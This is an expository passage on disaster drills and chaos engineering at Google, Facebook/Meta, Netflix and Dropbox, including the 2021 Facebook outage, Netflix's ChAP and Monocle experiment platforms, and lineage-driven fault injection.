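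GameDay tests whether a system survives a disaster, while a planned Chubby outage tests whether the services that call Chubby rely on it being more available than Google promised. These outages can miss some dependencies. A dependency that an engineer adds the day after an outage can stay hidden for months, and a program that needs Chubby only when it starts would survive a short outage if it was already running.

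Google does something similar with a set of servers that make internal services reachable from outside for testing. Their support team promises only to respond within one business day, so the servers could be down for 48 hours before anyone has to act. *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) reports that experimental services nevertheless came to depend on these servers and then became important, and that a few hours of downtime caused "widespread consternation". Once a quarter, the servers' owners now send a warning and then block everything except a short list of permitted services, for several hours or until a major problem appears. This gives them a list of the services that shouldn't have been using the servers, which they then help to move.

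### Facebook's storm drills

Hurricane Sandy also led to Facebook's programme. The storm came within 30 miles of the company's data centre in Ashburn, Virginia, and within a few hundred miles of another in Forest City, North Carolina. Facebook had only three major data centres at the time, according to Meta (2023), as the company has been called since 2021. Ashburn was the hub for its fibre-optic links to the rest of the world, and Forest City held the primary copy of all its MySQL databases. Neither was damaged, but losing either would have been devastating.

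Facebook then put about two dozen of its technical leaders in charge of Project Storm (SiliconANGLE, 2016). The drills usually involved all of Facebook's engineers and much of the rest of the company (Data Center Knowledge, 2016). In the best-known early drill, in 2014, Facebook turned off tens of megawatts for a whole day to see how its systems would respond, according to Jay Parikh, its head of engineering. Data Center Knowledge's *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency* (2014) adds that some people had doubted the team would actually cut the power.

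A drill of this kind works only if the remaining data centres have enough spare capacity, which Facebook bought for the purpose, and if engineers can move the work there without breaking it. Facebook calls this process draining, and engineers have to move the services in the right order. In the online shop, the web servers call the recommendation service. If engineers move recommendations to another data centre first, every page is delayed while the web servers wait for a response from far away. Engineers should therefore redirect the visitors first and move recommendations afterwards.

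### Maelstrom

*Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes the system of the same name that Facebook built to do this. Each service has a runbook, a list of tasks such as shifting traffic, moving data or restarting programs. The runbooks record which tasks must finish before others can start, and together they form a graph of dependencies for the whole data centre. Maelstrom starts a task only when the tasks it depends on are complete and its own starting conditions hold, and it runs independent tasks in parallel. Operators can skip or stop tasks, and in a real disaster they can override particular conditions.

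A messaging service keeps each user connected to one machine, so Maelstrom moves its traffic in two tasks. The first sends new connections elsewhere. The second cuts the remaining old connections once their number has fallen below a threshold, and those users reconnect to another data centre. Maelstrom also moves traffic in steps and monitors the health of the receiving data centres, since a sudden shift could overload them. If a task takes much longer than usual, Maelstrom stops and alerts an operator.

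Facebook used Maelstrom for two kinds of test. It ran drain tests several times a week, at busy and quiet hours, moving user traffic and internal work out of a running data centre. Users were not supposed to notice. In quarterly storm tests, engineers also stopped data replication and disconnected the data centre from the network to check that everything else could work without it.

The first drain tests covered only the web servers, took more than ten hours and were repeatedly interrupted. By 2018 Maelstrom could drain all user traffic in under 40 minutes. The next figures come from a real disaster in which Facebook drained a whole data centre. The last column shows how long Veeraraghavan and colleagues estimate it would take to move the services one at a time.

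| Step | With Maelstrom | One service at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Drain web traffic | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Drain all user traffic | 40 minutes | about 4.4 hours |
| Drain all services | 110 minutes | about 11.6 hours |
| Restore all services | 2 hours | about 11.2 hours |

The tests also found dependencies that nobody had recorded. In one test, operators restored web traffic after 55 minutes while a service it needed was still drained. Errors rose in proportion to the traffic and continued until somebody restored the missing service, more than five hours later. Another failure occurred when Facebook switched data copying back on after a real network fault. The storage system began copying the backlog at more than ten times its normal rate, which filled the network and delayed other services. Engineers added limits afterwards. Both failures happened while restoring a data centre, which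 a company practises only if its drills include recovery.

Maelstrom helped with more than 100 real incidents in about four years. In one, cuts to fibre-optic cables removed over 85% of a data centre's connection to the rest of Facebook. Operators moved most user traffic away in about 17 minutes and everything else in about an hour and a half. In another, a wrong setting crashed every copy of a search component in one data centre. Detecting the problem took 2 minutes and draining traffic from the data centre took 7, so the harm lasted 9 minutes. Finding the cause took 20 minutes, so without the drain the harm would have lasted at least 22.

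As with Netflix's database reboot, this record is stronger evidence than another successful drill. But Veeraraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a disaster affects only part of the infrastructure, leaving somewhere to send the traffic. They also warn that if malformed requests are causing the crashes, moving those requests to a healthy data centre spreads the failure.

### The outage of 4 October 2021

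On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice-president of infrastructure, published a detailed explanation the next day. The sequence was as follows:

1. During routine maintenance, an engineer issued a command to check how much capacity was available on the backbone, the network that connects Facebook's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead.
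2. An audit tool should have blocked the command. It contained a bug and let the command through.
3. Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses, lost contact with the data centres. They sit in many smaller sites around the world. Each site announces a route to itself, so that other networks know where to send their queries. If a site can't reach the data centres, it automatically withdraws its routes, because its own connection is presumably faulty. This time every site lost contact, and they all withdrew their routes.
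4. The name servers were still running, but nobody could reach them. Browsers and apps could no longer find Facebook.
5. Engineers couldn't get into the data centres remotely, because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down. Many of their internal tools had also stopped, since the tools relied on the same name servers.

Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage* quotes Janardhan on the command and the audit bug. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that employees were also locked out of their offices and couldn't use the company's security login. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where its security rules made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to change even with physical access. Janardhan thought this protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare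 event.

Outsiders can confirm only part of Facebook's account of the outage. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* describes how the routes vanished and name lookups failed, as seen from another network. APNIC's *Learning from Facebook's mistakes* (2021) prefers that description to Facebook's first statement, which it finds uninformative. Facebook is the only source for the command, the audit bug and the role of the drills. BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance* calls Janardhan's post the strongest source on the cause but notes that it is not an independent investigation.

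Like the fallback that brought down Amazon's shop around 2001, the automatic withdrawal was a sensible response to a local fault. If one site loses its connection, withdrawing its routes sends users to a better one. But every site withdrew its routes at once, which left no better site to send users to. A test that disconnected only one site would have confirmed that the rule worked.

In the last stage of the recovery, after the backbone returned, Facebook had to restore services gradually. Power use in individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden surge could have damaged electrical systems, overwhelmed caches and caused new crashes. Janardhan credited the storm drills with giving engineers the experience to manage the rising load, which they did without another system-wide failure. This is plausible, because the drills had for years included restoring whole data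 centres, though nobody can say how the recovery would have gone without them.

Facebook had never run a storm drill that simulated the loss of the global backbone. Its drills removed one part and moved the work to the others. Maelstrom's central assumption was that healthy parts would remain to take the work, and none did when the backbone was lost. Engineers had to reconnect the data centres by hand before their practice in moving traffic was of any use.

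The missing drill would have been difficult to run because disconnecting the backbone would have caused the same outage. But engineers could have tested most of the pieces separately. They could have given the audit tool a dangerous command on a simulated network and checked whether the tool blocked it. Johnny Young, a security expert formerly at IBM, told Communications of the ACM that it was alarming for one such tool to be a single point of failure. Engineers could also have asked a team to repair a router with no name servers, internal tools or remote access. Google's earthquake drill, whose results were published in 2012, had already shown that a large outage can lock engineers out of the machines they need for the repair.

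### The programmes in 2025 and 2026

Facebook, now Meta, has since made its drills more severe. In the winter of 2022 it faced possible electricity shortages in Europe, where a grid operator might ask it to cut the consumption of a region, a group of five or six data-centre buildings, by 50% to 100%. The company began drills called "Power Storms", in which it moves traffic out of a region, shuts down every server in an orderly way and then restarts everything. Meta says it had never shut down a working production region before. That claim is hard to reconcile with Parikh's account of 2014, unless he meant a single data centre or a reduction in its load.

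The first Power Storm revealed a fault in Twine, the system that starts and stops Meta's services. Twine responded to its own shutdown signal and shut down too early, leaving other services running with nothing to stop them. Meta now lets Twine's own components ignore such signals. The company has also run drills in which it disconnects two regions at once. It doesn't have enough spare capacity for that, so it turns off less important features and postpones or rejects some requests.

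Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On*, published in June 2026, describes a drill in which engineers cut the power to a whole region at once, without the hours of warning that an orderly shutdown needs. They take no precautions beforehand and wait about as long as they would in a real incident before redirecting work elsewhere. The hardest part is restarting. Two services that depend on each other can run together for years, but neither can start after a total power cut. Meta uses automated tests to look for such circular dependencies before new software reaches production, and keeps a recovery kit that can start Twine without the services it normally needs.

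Meta worked up to sudden power cuts gradually, testing first regions that were not yet in use and copies of production regions, then its newest and smallest production regions, and finally large ones that held important storage and AI work. It decided in advance that brief errors were acceptable, but data loss, permanent damage to a building or lasting effects outside the region were not. The power cuts have mostly tested storage and databases so far, and Meta plans to extend them to regions that serve live client traffic. Neither of its two accounts describes a drill for the loss of the whole backbone.

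Some of the tools have also helped in a real incident. @Scale (2026), the site of Meta's engineering conference, describes a software change that stopped the scheduler for a group of servers. Engineers drained the traffic, which kept the outage short for most users. They then restarted the scheduler with Belljar, a set of tools Meta also uses to find circular dependencies.

Google has said much less in public about DiRT in recent years. In June 2020 Treynor described it as a regular series of real and fictitious incidents across the company, and said its simulated natural disasters had helped prepare Google for the pandemic, when employees couldn't come to the office. It is unclear how the programme works in 2026.

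### Drills compared with random server kills

A drill can find failures that involve many parts of a company at once. Chaos Monkey terminates one server at a time, which the login system easily survives. Had it run at Google, it might never have revealed that engineers can't log in when a particular data centre is down, or that the people who approve requests all work in one town. It also can't test restarting everything from nothing. Netflix's Chaos Gorilla and Chaos Kong imitate the loss of a whole zone or region, but they mainly test the movement of traffic.

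Random kills can find defects sooner than drills because they happen more often. If an engineer introduces a defect on a random day of the year, an annual drill finds it after six months on average, and a quarterly one after about six weeks. If Chaos Monkey terminates a server in the group every five working days on average, it finds a defect in the handling of lost servers in about a week, while the engineer still remembers the change. Nobody has months to prepare, and the test takes few resources. Chaos Monkey also repeats the same test, whereas a DiRT exercise ran each scenario only once, so a success could be luck.

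Facebook's drain tests come closest to combining the two, because they cover hundreds of services, run several times a week and need no staff unless something goes wrong. But they start with a working data centre, whose network, login system and monitoring are all available to help move traffic elsewhere.

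## Netflix's controlled experiments in production and their safety limits

Netflix ran fault injection as a controlled experiment, in which one group of users gets the fault and a similar group does not. When Google staged its earthquake or Facebook drained a data centre, engineers had no similar group of unaffected users for comparison. They could compare the service before, during and after the test, but traffic changes all day, so a small effect is easy to miss. Netflix's Failure Injection Testing (FIT), announced in October 2014, makes chosen requests fail or slow down. Its Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP), which Netflix engineers were presenting by 2016, uses FIT to run controlled experiments on live viewers.

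### Attaching the fault to a request

FIT replaced Latency Monkey, which slowed a service for all its callers. Andrus and colleagues instead attached the fault to individual requests. All requests from televisions, phones and browsers enter Netflix through a gateway called Zuul, which holds a list of current tests. If a request falls within a test's scope, Zuul adds a label to it, such as "fail calls to the bookmarks service". Each service passes the label on with every further call.

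Netflix's programs share software libraries for calling other services, reading caches and using databases. These libraries contain injection points, where the code checks each request for a label before doing its normal work. If the label names that component, the library waits for a set time or returns an error. A request without a label passes through the same servers and works normally.

Engineers usually start with a single test account or device, move on to a small percentage of live requests, and can raise the share to 100% if nothing goes wrong. They can also combine faults, as in one scenario where all services fail except the minimum needed for streaming. Netflix automated the test of this scenario with software that opens Netflix on a device, browses several lists, picks a video and starts playing it.

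A test on one device can show that a fallback works, but not what happens when thousands of calls fail together. To find that out, engineers could use FIT on, say, 10% of customer traffic. Hochstein says the percentage is hard to choose, because customers suffer needlessly if it is too high and nobody can tell whether the fault did any damage if it is too low. If one in ten of the affected viewers can't start a video, Netflix's total video starts fall by only 1%, which is hard to see on a graph that rises and falls all day.

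Picking requests at random also lets retries hide the failure. If every request has a 10% chance of failing, a viewer whose video doesn't start will probably succeed by pressing play again, since only one viewer in a hundred fails twice in a row. In a full outage, every attempt fails. Haley Tucker, a Netflix engineer who worked on ChAP, made a similar point on Gremlin's podcast *Break Things on Purpose*. She said some Netflix service is almost always serving a fallback somewhere, and the customer's next try reaches a healthy server. These isolated fallbacks reveal little about an outage in which the service returns only fallbacks. ChAP therefore assigns the fault by user and keeps each user in the same group for the whole experiment.

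### The bookmarks experiment

*Automating chaos experiments in production* explains ChAP through the bookmarks service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. Netflix's engineers regard it as optional. If it fails, viewers have to find their own place in the film, but they should still be able to watch. In the example, the service that calls it, named API, runs on 180 servers. The experiment works as follows:

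1. An engineer enters the fault (fail all calls to bookmarks) and the service to observe (API).
2. ChAP starts two small copies of the API cluster with the same settings, one for the control group and one for the experiment group. Each should be 1% of the original size, which is 1.8 servers, so each gets two. They register under new names and receive no traffic yet.
3. ChAP starts a program that counts successful and failed video starts in each group.
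4. Zuul picks 1% of active users at random for the control group and another 1% for the experiment group. It labels their requests so that they go to the matching cluster, and adds the fault to the experiment group's labels.
5. A dashboard compares the two groups while the experiment runs.
6. ChAP withdraws the labels and deletes both clusters. Kayenta, a program that Netflix also uses to check new software releases, then tests whether the groups differed by more than chance would explain.

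The control group gets its own new cluster so that both groups run on two freshly started servers. Otherwise, a difference between them might come from the servers' age or number rather than the fault.

The separate clusters also make the effect on the servers visible. If ChAP spread the affected 1% of users over all 180 servers, about 1% of each server's calls to bookmarks would fail, which would hardly affect the servers. On the experiment group's two servers, every call to bookmarks fails, as it would in a real outage. Those two servers share traffic that would normally occupy 1.8, so each carries about 10% less load than usual. The comparison is still fair because the control group's servers carry the same reduced load, but the experiment might miss a weakness that appears only at full load.

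ChAP counts the video starts reported by Netflix's servers and by viewers' devices. It also compares the servers' request rates, response times, errors and processor use. Tucker told Gremlin that the platform stops an experiment if it harms users, since there is no reason to continue once it has found a problem. If users are unaffected but the servers come close to their limits, the experiment runs to the end and the service's owners learn about the strain afterwards.

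*A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier, smaller version of ChAP. In a 30-minute run, it diverted 0.3% of requests, split equally between the two groups, and an engineer then compared the graphs by eye. ChAP could later stop experiments automatically. In one real experiment, which a Netflix engineer presented in LaunchDarkly's *Testing in Production the Netflix Way*, video starts in the two groups diverged sharply although both received the same share of traffic, and ChAP ended the run early.

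### Limiting the harm

A simple formula gives the number of videos that fail to start because of an experiment:

failed starts = r × s × p × t

Here r is the number of video starts per second, s the share of users affected, p the probability that an affected start fails, and t the time in seconds until the experiment stops. Suppose viewers start 1,000 videos a second, the experiment affects 1% of them, and every affected start fails. The experiment then causes 3,000 failed starts if it stops after 300 seconds, and 100 if it stops after 10 seconds.

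These two times roughly match the delays in Netflix's two data sources. The newest reliable data in Atlas, its main monitoring system, was typically five minutes old. ChAP therefore uses Mantis, another internal system, which sends the counts for both groups once a second with a delay of a few seconds. ChAP uses these counts for its main abort condition, a measured threshold at which an experiment stops automatically.

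Netflix also limits all the experiments running at once to a combined 5% of the traffic in any of its three regions. If the control groups count towards the limit, two experiments the size of the bookmarks one can run together, but a third has to wait. In a region with 1,000 starts a second, at most 15,000 starts could fail in five minutes under this limit.

ChAP runs experiments only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. As with Chaos Monkey, this means engineers are at work to respond. The smaller daytime audience also lowers r.

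No experiment may run during a failover, when Netflix moves the traffic of one region to the other two. If the three regions carry equal traffic, the load on each of the remaining two rises by half. A pair of servers that ChAP had sized for 1% of normal traffic would then carry one and a half times as much, and the results would mean little. A failover also suggests that something is already wrong. When ChAP detects a failover, it stops the experiments in progress and holds back those in the queue.

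Anyone at Netflix can also press a button that stops every experiment. Tucker explained that during an outage nobody should spend time debating whether an experiment is to blame. QCon's *Learning to Bend but Not Break*, the slides of a talk she gave, adds three more reasons to stop:

- The control group has too many errors. Something other than the injected fault is then causing trouble, and the comparison is no longer useful.
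- The fault-injection code produces errors unrelated to the experiment.
- Part of the platform crashes, such as the monitoring. Without measurements there is no automatic limit on t.

Netflix takes extra care before the winter holidays by scheduling periods when experiments don't run automatically. Engineers can override these periods and start an experiment by hand, so this limit depends partly on their judgement.

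### How small a drop ChAP can detect

Reducing s and t protects viewers but also leaves less data. In the example, 1,000 starts a second, 1% of users and 300 seconds give 3,000 expected starts in each group. If starts are independent, the count in each group has a standard deviation of √3,000, or about 55, and the difference between the groups has a standard deviation of √6,000, or about 77. A conventional statistical test detects a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, here about 152 starts, or 5% of the expected count.

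A fault that stops 5% of videos from starting would therefore go undetected about half the time, and a smaller fault more often. Video starts have to drop by about 7% for an 80% chance of detection. The table gives the 1.96 threshold for runs of other lengths.

| Length of run | Expected starts per group | Smallest drop flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 28% |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 5% |
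| 30 minutes | 18,000 | 2% |
| About 2 hours | 77,000 | 1% |

An experiment can be stopped within ten seconds only when the damage is severe. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many starts, so a mild fault can harm more people before it is detected. A fault that prevents 5% of starts causes about 150 failures in the five minutes needed to flag it, while one that prevents 1% would take two hours to flag and cause about 770. ChAP's experiments typically last 30 minutes, so the 1% fault would more likely cause 180 failures and go unnoticed.

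Real data is noisier than this calculation assumes, because one viewer may start several videos or try the same one repeatedly. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would also stop many harmless experiments if ChAP applied it every second for half an hour. The automatic stop therefore uses a cruder check meant to detect serious damage, and Kayenta's more careful analysis runs at the end.

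The safety limits have no single correct setting. Hochstein reported that run length, share of traffic and stop thresholds all needed a lot of tuning. According to *Netflix ChAP (Chaos Automation Platform)*, an undated page on the engineering wiki sysdesign-wiki, Netflix later used ChAP to check new versions of its catalogue data and had to choose different thresholds for those ten-minute runs.

### Full thread pools and fallbacks that failed

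According to Tucker's slides, the platform found 14 vulnerabilities and caused no outages when Netflix let it generate and run experiments by itself. The best-documented kind of vulnerability involves thread pools. Netflix wraps calls between services in a library called Hystrix, which provides timeouts, fallbacks and circuit breakers. By default, each wrapped call has a pool of ten threads, and each thread handles one call at a time, so if a call takes T seconds, the pool can complete at most 10/T calls per second.

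If calls normally take 20 milliseconds, ten threads can handle 500 a second. In one experiment, ChAP added about 900 milliseconds to every call, which would cut that maximum to about 11 a second. When no thread is free, Hystrix rejects the call and serves the fallback. After enough failures the circuit breaker opens, and for a while every call gets the fallback, including those that would have succeeded.

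The timeout should have prevented this by abandoning slow calls and freeing their threads. But it was much longer than the time in which 99% of normal calls finished, so the engineers shortened it. In general, the number of calls per second multiplied by the timeout in seconds has to stay below the number of threads. A server that makes 40 calls a second with ten threads needs a timeout below a quarter of a second, so a one-second timeout would be too long, even though it might seem reasonable.

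The QCon slides include a more dangerous case, in which nearly 89% of the traffic in a playback cluster depended on a call to the licence service that had no fallback. With a 376-millisecond delay, ten threads can complete at most 27 calls a second, and the experiment produced rejected calls. Engineers tested the fix in ChAP before releasing it. After a day of normal use, the team reported that every bad measurement for that call had improved, some tenfold.

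This is a good argument for ChAP's design. A test on a single phone would never fill ten threads, and neither would slow calls from 1% of users spread over 180 servers. A test copy of the system could reveal the problem, but only with a realistic load and the same settings as production.

Other experiments showed that some services their owners considered optional were critical. Netflix shows small badges beside a title, such as "HD", and if the badging service fails, viewers should see the title without them. In her slides, Tucker presents it as a surprise that badging was critical despite its fallback. She told Gremlin that this sort of failure can happen when several services in a row handle the error correctly and pass on a fallback that the viewer's device can't process. Testing any one of those services on its own would not reveal the problem.

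An experiment can also reveal how customers react. Netflix had split its playback service into a critical part and a non-critical part so that trouble in one would not affect the other. When engineers tested a failure of the non-critical part, traffic to the critical part rose by 25%. The split works only if the critical part has enough spare capacity for the extra requests.

Repeating an experiment is also useful because the software changes between runs. The playback service passed one test in which ChAP slowed its calls to a customer tag service. It failed a later round, apparently because it waited up to 300 milliseconds for the tags and then had too little time left to call the service that supplies video addresses. When little has changed since the last successful run, engineers have far fewer possible causes to check than they would after an outage.

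It is hard to say how much more reliable these discoveries made Netflix. Adrian Colyer, who reviewed *Automating chaos experiments in production* on his blog, noted that the paper sums up the benefit in a single sentence and wished for more detail. Tucker reports 14 vulnerabilities but doesn't give the number of experiments or estimate how many outages the repairs prevented. Netflix also found some inconsistent timeouts without an experiment, just by displaying all the settings in one place.

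According to the IEEE Computer Society, a professional association, the programme's main drawbacks are that it takes four full-time engineers and that its experiments may do harm, though this should be orders of magnitude smaller than the harm they prevent. In the earlier example, a fault that stops every video would cause 100 failed starts in a ten-second experiment and 3.6 million in an hour-long outage. That comparison strongly favours ChAP, but only for faults that would otherwise have reached all viewers.

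### What the experiments miss

ChAP can miss a complete failure on a device that few people own. Netflix runs on thousands of kinds of device. If a particular television accounts for 0.1% of viewing, it contributes about 3 of the 3,000 starts in each group, and losing all 3 would be far too small a change for ChAP to detect. Netflix could include more owners of rare devices, but the team was reluctant to expose them to more of the risk. Netflix does repeat experiments in different regions and at different times of day, which changes the mix of devices.

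Errors are normally rare, so counting them instead of successful starts would make even a small group of broken devices stand out, but a single device that keeps retrying would stand out too. If 1% of starts normally fail, each group should record about 30 errors in five minutes, and one faulty television that retries every two seconds adds 150. The engineers had to raise the error threshold for the automatic stop substantially, which made the stop less sensitive to real harm. Colyer suggested tracking error rates per device.

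FIT can produce only one type of error at each injection point, and this contributed to a missed incident. An experiment made a service appear to return errors, and the system coped well. In a later incident, the directory that other services use to find that service listed none of its servers. The experiment had not tested whether callers could handle an empty list.

Basiri and colleagues noted that FIT could not affect the calls a service makes while starting up, because those don't begin with a viewer's request. FIT injects errors and delays, so it would not test what happens if a bookmarks service promptly returns the wrong place in the film. The number of video starts probably wouldn't reveal that fault either.

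A small experiment can also hide an overload. Basiri and colleagues give an example with three services, A, B and C, in which A calls B and B calls C. If C is overloaded, B starts to fail, and A's fallback is to call C directly, which makes the overload worse. If this fallback doubles the calls each affected user sends to C, an experiment on 1% of users raises C's load by 1%, which C can easily handle, while a real outage doubles it. An engineer could spot the extra calls by comparing the groups, but C would look healthy. Slides from a 2016 talk, also titled *Automating chaos experiments in production*, list copying several services at once as future work, which would let an experiment put C under realistic strain.

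The need for human work also limited the experiments. At first, teams had to set up their own, and only a few did so regularly. The ChAP team worked directly with promising candidates, but this did not lead to widespread use. It then built Monocle, which chooses and runs experiments automatically. Someone still had to check each apparent weakness before reporting it, because false alarms would make service owners lose trust in the platform. Tucker said that Netflix had turned the automatic runs on and off because they found problems faster than engineers could trace the causes.

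The safety code can also have bugs. Hochstein warned that limiting the harm from experiments makes a system more complex, which is especially risky when the fault-injection code is in a library that every application uses. He showed an error log from a crash in FIT's code that occurred while it was deciding whether to inject a fault into a request. The surrounding code seems to have caught the error, but a similar error, if uncaught, could disrupt requests outside the experiment.

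### When the experiment causes the outage

Hahn's slides for *Failure at Netflix Velocity* may describe one such case. They follow a test that began with a delay of 50 milliseconds and an impact of 1%, rose in steps to 250 milliseconds at 100%, moved to 500 milliseconds at 50%, and then dropped straight to zero. Just before these steps, the slides show the message "Cannot Connect to the Netflix Service", which suggests an outage but doesn't prove one. This may be the Latency Monkey episode that Hahn recalled in his other talk.

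Other companies have documented clearer cases. At Google, for example, engineers blocked one test database in a hundred and locked people out of important systems, even though reviewers had checked the plan thoroughly and thought its scope was well defined. The engineers then failed to follow an incident procedure that was only a few weeks old, so some affected teams and customers didn't learn what was happening.

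Dropbox, which stores files online, had a similar surprise in 2021. Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham (2022), in *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness*, explain that the company wanted to disconnect its main site in San Jose and practised first in Dallas, where it had two data centres and few critical services. Engineers unplugged one building's network cables and planned to wait 30 minutes. Dropbox's availability to customers began to fall, and after about four minutes the engineers aborted the test and started reconnecting the cables.

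Disconnecting one building did harm because programs in the other building still depended on its proxies, servers that relay requests to Amazon's storage service. A few weeks later, Dropbox moved traffic away from such local services before disconnecting both buildings for the full 30 minutes, and availability was not affected. In November 2021 the company unplugged San Jose and stayed online.

Engineers at both Dropbox and Google misjudged s, the share of users at risk, because they did not know about a dependency, so choosing a small part of the system gave little protection. The outcome then depended on t, the time needed to stop. Dropbox could plug the cables back in, but Google's first attempt to undo its change failed and full recovery took an hour. ChAP experiments are easier to stop because Zuul only has to stop adding labels. But ending an experiment can't repair all the damage.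 For example, if the injected fault prevented a service from saving a viewer's bookmark, the bookmark may be lost.

Some exercises interrupt service even when they succeed. At the start of 2021, Dropbox's monthly practice failovers each caused eight or nine minutes of downtime, which the company later reduced to four or five. In May 2020, a failover script stopped halfway and left Dropbox unavailable for 47 minutes. This may have been one of the quarterly failover exercises the company was running at the time, but Hardson-Hurley and colleagues do not call it an exercise.

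A routine test of Google's automation sent two requests in a row to shut down the same small group of servers. The first failed. When the automation ran again, it received an empty list of servers and passed the list to the machine database, which treated it as every machine of that type in the world and scheduled their disks for erasure. The shutdown command was not idempotent, and repeating it affected far more servers than the original request covered. Engineers stopped the automation and moved all traffic to larger sites within an hour. Users noticed slower responses at most, but restoring most of the lost capacity took three days.

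A test can also contribute to an outage days later. *Quick thoughts on the GCP europe-west2-b outage*, a post on Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, examines Google's report on a power failure in one of its London availability zones. On 14 October 2026, a quarterly test of the emergency generators revealed a problem. To repair it, engineers opened a circuit breaker on one of the two power feeds, which left the zone running on the other. Five days later, an underground cable fault cut that feed too.

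The generators should have started, but their two controllers checked only whether each feed had voltage. The feed under repair still had voltage up to the open breaker, so both controllers treated the zone as powered. They also rejected the engineers' commands to switch to the generators. The batteries ran down, and parts of the zone had no power for 54 minutes, until engineers connected a standby supply. Google later changed the controllers to check the breaker's position as well.

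## Choosing which faults to inject

The London zone lost power only because several faults coincided. The number of such combinations that engineers could test grows quickly with the number of components. If each of a system's n components can either work or fail, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Three components have 8, and 100 components have about 10³⁰.

Engineers would learn very little by drawing at random from all of these combinations. A typical draw breaks about 50 of the 100 components, so the system almost certainly fails and nobody learns why. The useful combinations are the smallest ones that cause a failure, but they are hard to hit by chance. Alvaro and Andrus worked through the numbers for 100 services in their 2016 talk *Monkeys in Lab Coats*. The table adds the case of two faults and the time needed to try every combination if each experiment takes 30 minutes, as ChAP experiments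 typically do.

| Faults at once | Combinations | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 days |
| 2 | 4,950 | 103 days |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 224 years |
| 7 | 16 billion | about 900,000 years |

When faults aren't chosen at random, an expert usually chooses them. *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* (Alvaro and Tymon, 2017) describes a chaos engineer who interviews the teams behind the services, studies records of which service calls which, forms a mental model of how the system copes with faults, and picks the faults most likely to defeat it. This finds bugs, but the model stays in one person's head and has to be redone whenever the services change. As far as Alvaro and Tymon knew, Kyle Kingsbury, who invented the well-known database testing tool Jepsen, had found every bug reported with it.

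### Monocle's scores

Monocle, the Netflix program that generates experiments for ChAP, ranks faults by a formula. It scores each dependency of a service. A dependency is either an RPC client, which is the code that calls another service, or a Hystrix command, the wrapper around such calls. *Automating chaos experiments in production* gives the first of two scores:

criticality = dependency priority × traffic weight × retry factor × number of interactions

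- The dependency priority is 100 for a Hystrix command and 1 for an RPC client, because Netflix wants to check the fallbacks first.
- The traffic weight depends on the largest share of incoming requests that used the dependency in the past week. It is 1,000 for 10% or more, 100 for 1% to 10%, 10 for 0.1% to 1%, and 0 for anything less.
- The retry factor is one plus the number of retries.
- The number of interactions is how many RPC clients the Hystrix command wraps or, for an RPC client, how many commands wrap it.

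Monocle then scores each possible experiment on that dependency:

prioritisation = criticality × safety × experiment weight

Safety is +1 or −1. The experiment weight is 3 for making the call fail, 2 for delaying it to just under the timeout, and 1 for delaying it past the timeout.

For example, a Hystrix command that 40% of requests use, with one retry and one RPC client inside it, has a criticality of 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 1 = 200,000. If the experiments are safe, the one that makes the call fail scores 600,000, and the two that delay it score 400,000 and 200,000. If only 5% of requests used the command, the top score would be 60,000. Monocle runs the experiments from highest score to lowest, skipping any that it ran recently or whose last failure nobody has examined yet.

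These scores order the queue but don't measure risk. A dependency with 11% of the traffic gets ten times the score of one with 9%, although an outage of either would affect a similar number of people.

Monocle never runs an experiment with a negative score. It marks a failure experiment as unsafe if the call has no fallback. It also excludes dependencies that engineers have blocked, those whose failure is known to stop people watching or signing in, and those for which it has no recent data. These rules are reasonable when the subjects are paying customers, since an experiment that confirms a known weakness does harm and reveals little. But they leave Netflix with no measurements from its weakest points. Engineers know that a call without a fallback will fail, but not how far the failure will spread or how well the service will recover.

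The traffic weight creates a less obvious gap, because a dependency used by fewer than 0.1% of requests scores zero and Monocle runs only experiments with positive scores. This can exclude a service that others call only when something else is broken, which is the kind of rarely used code that Amazon's engineers distrust. Monocle also generates experiments one dependency at a time, so it doesn't look for pairs of faults that are harmful together. It needs accurate data on settings and traffic, but not on how the services work together to produce a result.

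### Working backwards from a success

*Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) introduced a way to choose faults by examining how a request succeeded. The tester records everything that contributed to the result, which is called its lineage. A fault-tolerant system can produce the result in more than one way. A set of faults can cause a failure only if it blocks all of those ways, and a computer can search for such sets.

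Suppose the online shop gets its prices from a pricing service, P, which reads them from a cache, C. If the cache is down, P reads from a database, D, but the tester doesn't know about this fallback yet. In the formulas below, each letter means that the component it names fails, ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".

1. In a normal run, the request uses P and C. To block this path, at least one of them must fail: P ∨ C. The smallest solutions are {P} and {C}.
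2. The tester breaks C. The price still appears, and the new record shows that P called D. The faults now have to block this second path too, so the formula becomes (P ∨ C) ∧ (P ∨ D). Its smallest solutions are {P} and {C, D}.
3. The tester breaks P, and the price disappears. P is a single point of failure.
4. The tester breaks C and D together. Either the price disappears or a third path comes to light, which the tester adds to the formula.

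If there is no third path, three experiments cover all seven possible combinations of faults. There is no need to break D alone, because the normal path doesn't use it, or to break P with anything else, because breaking P alone causes a failure. Each experiment either finds a failure or reveals a path that rules out other experiments.

In an example from Alvaro and Andrus, a single run is enough to show the redundancy. A database stores a piece of data on two machines, A and B, and each machine can receive it through either of two broadcasts, 1 or 2. That gives four paths, and breaking all of them requires (A ∨ 1) ∧ (A ∨ 2) ∧ (B ∨ 2) ∧ (B ∨ 1). The smallest solutions are to lose both machines or both broadcasts. Losing one machine and one broadcast leaves a path open, so the tester can skip that combination.

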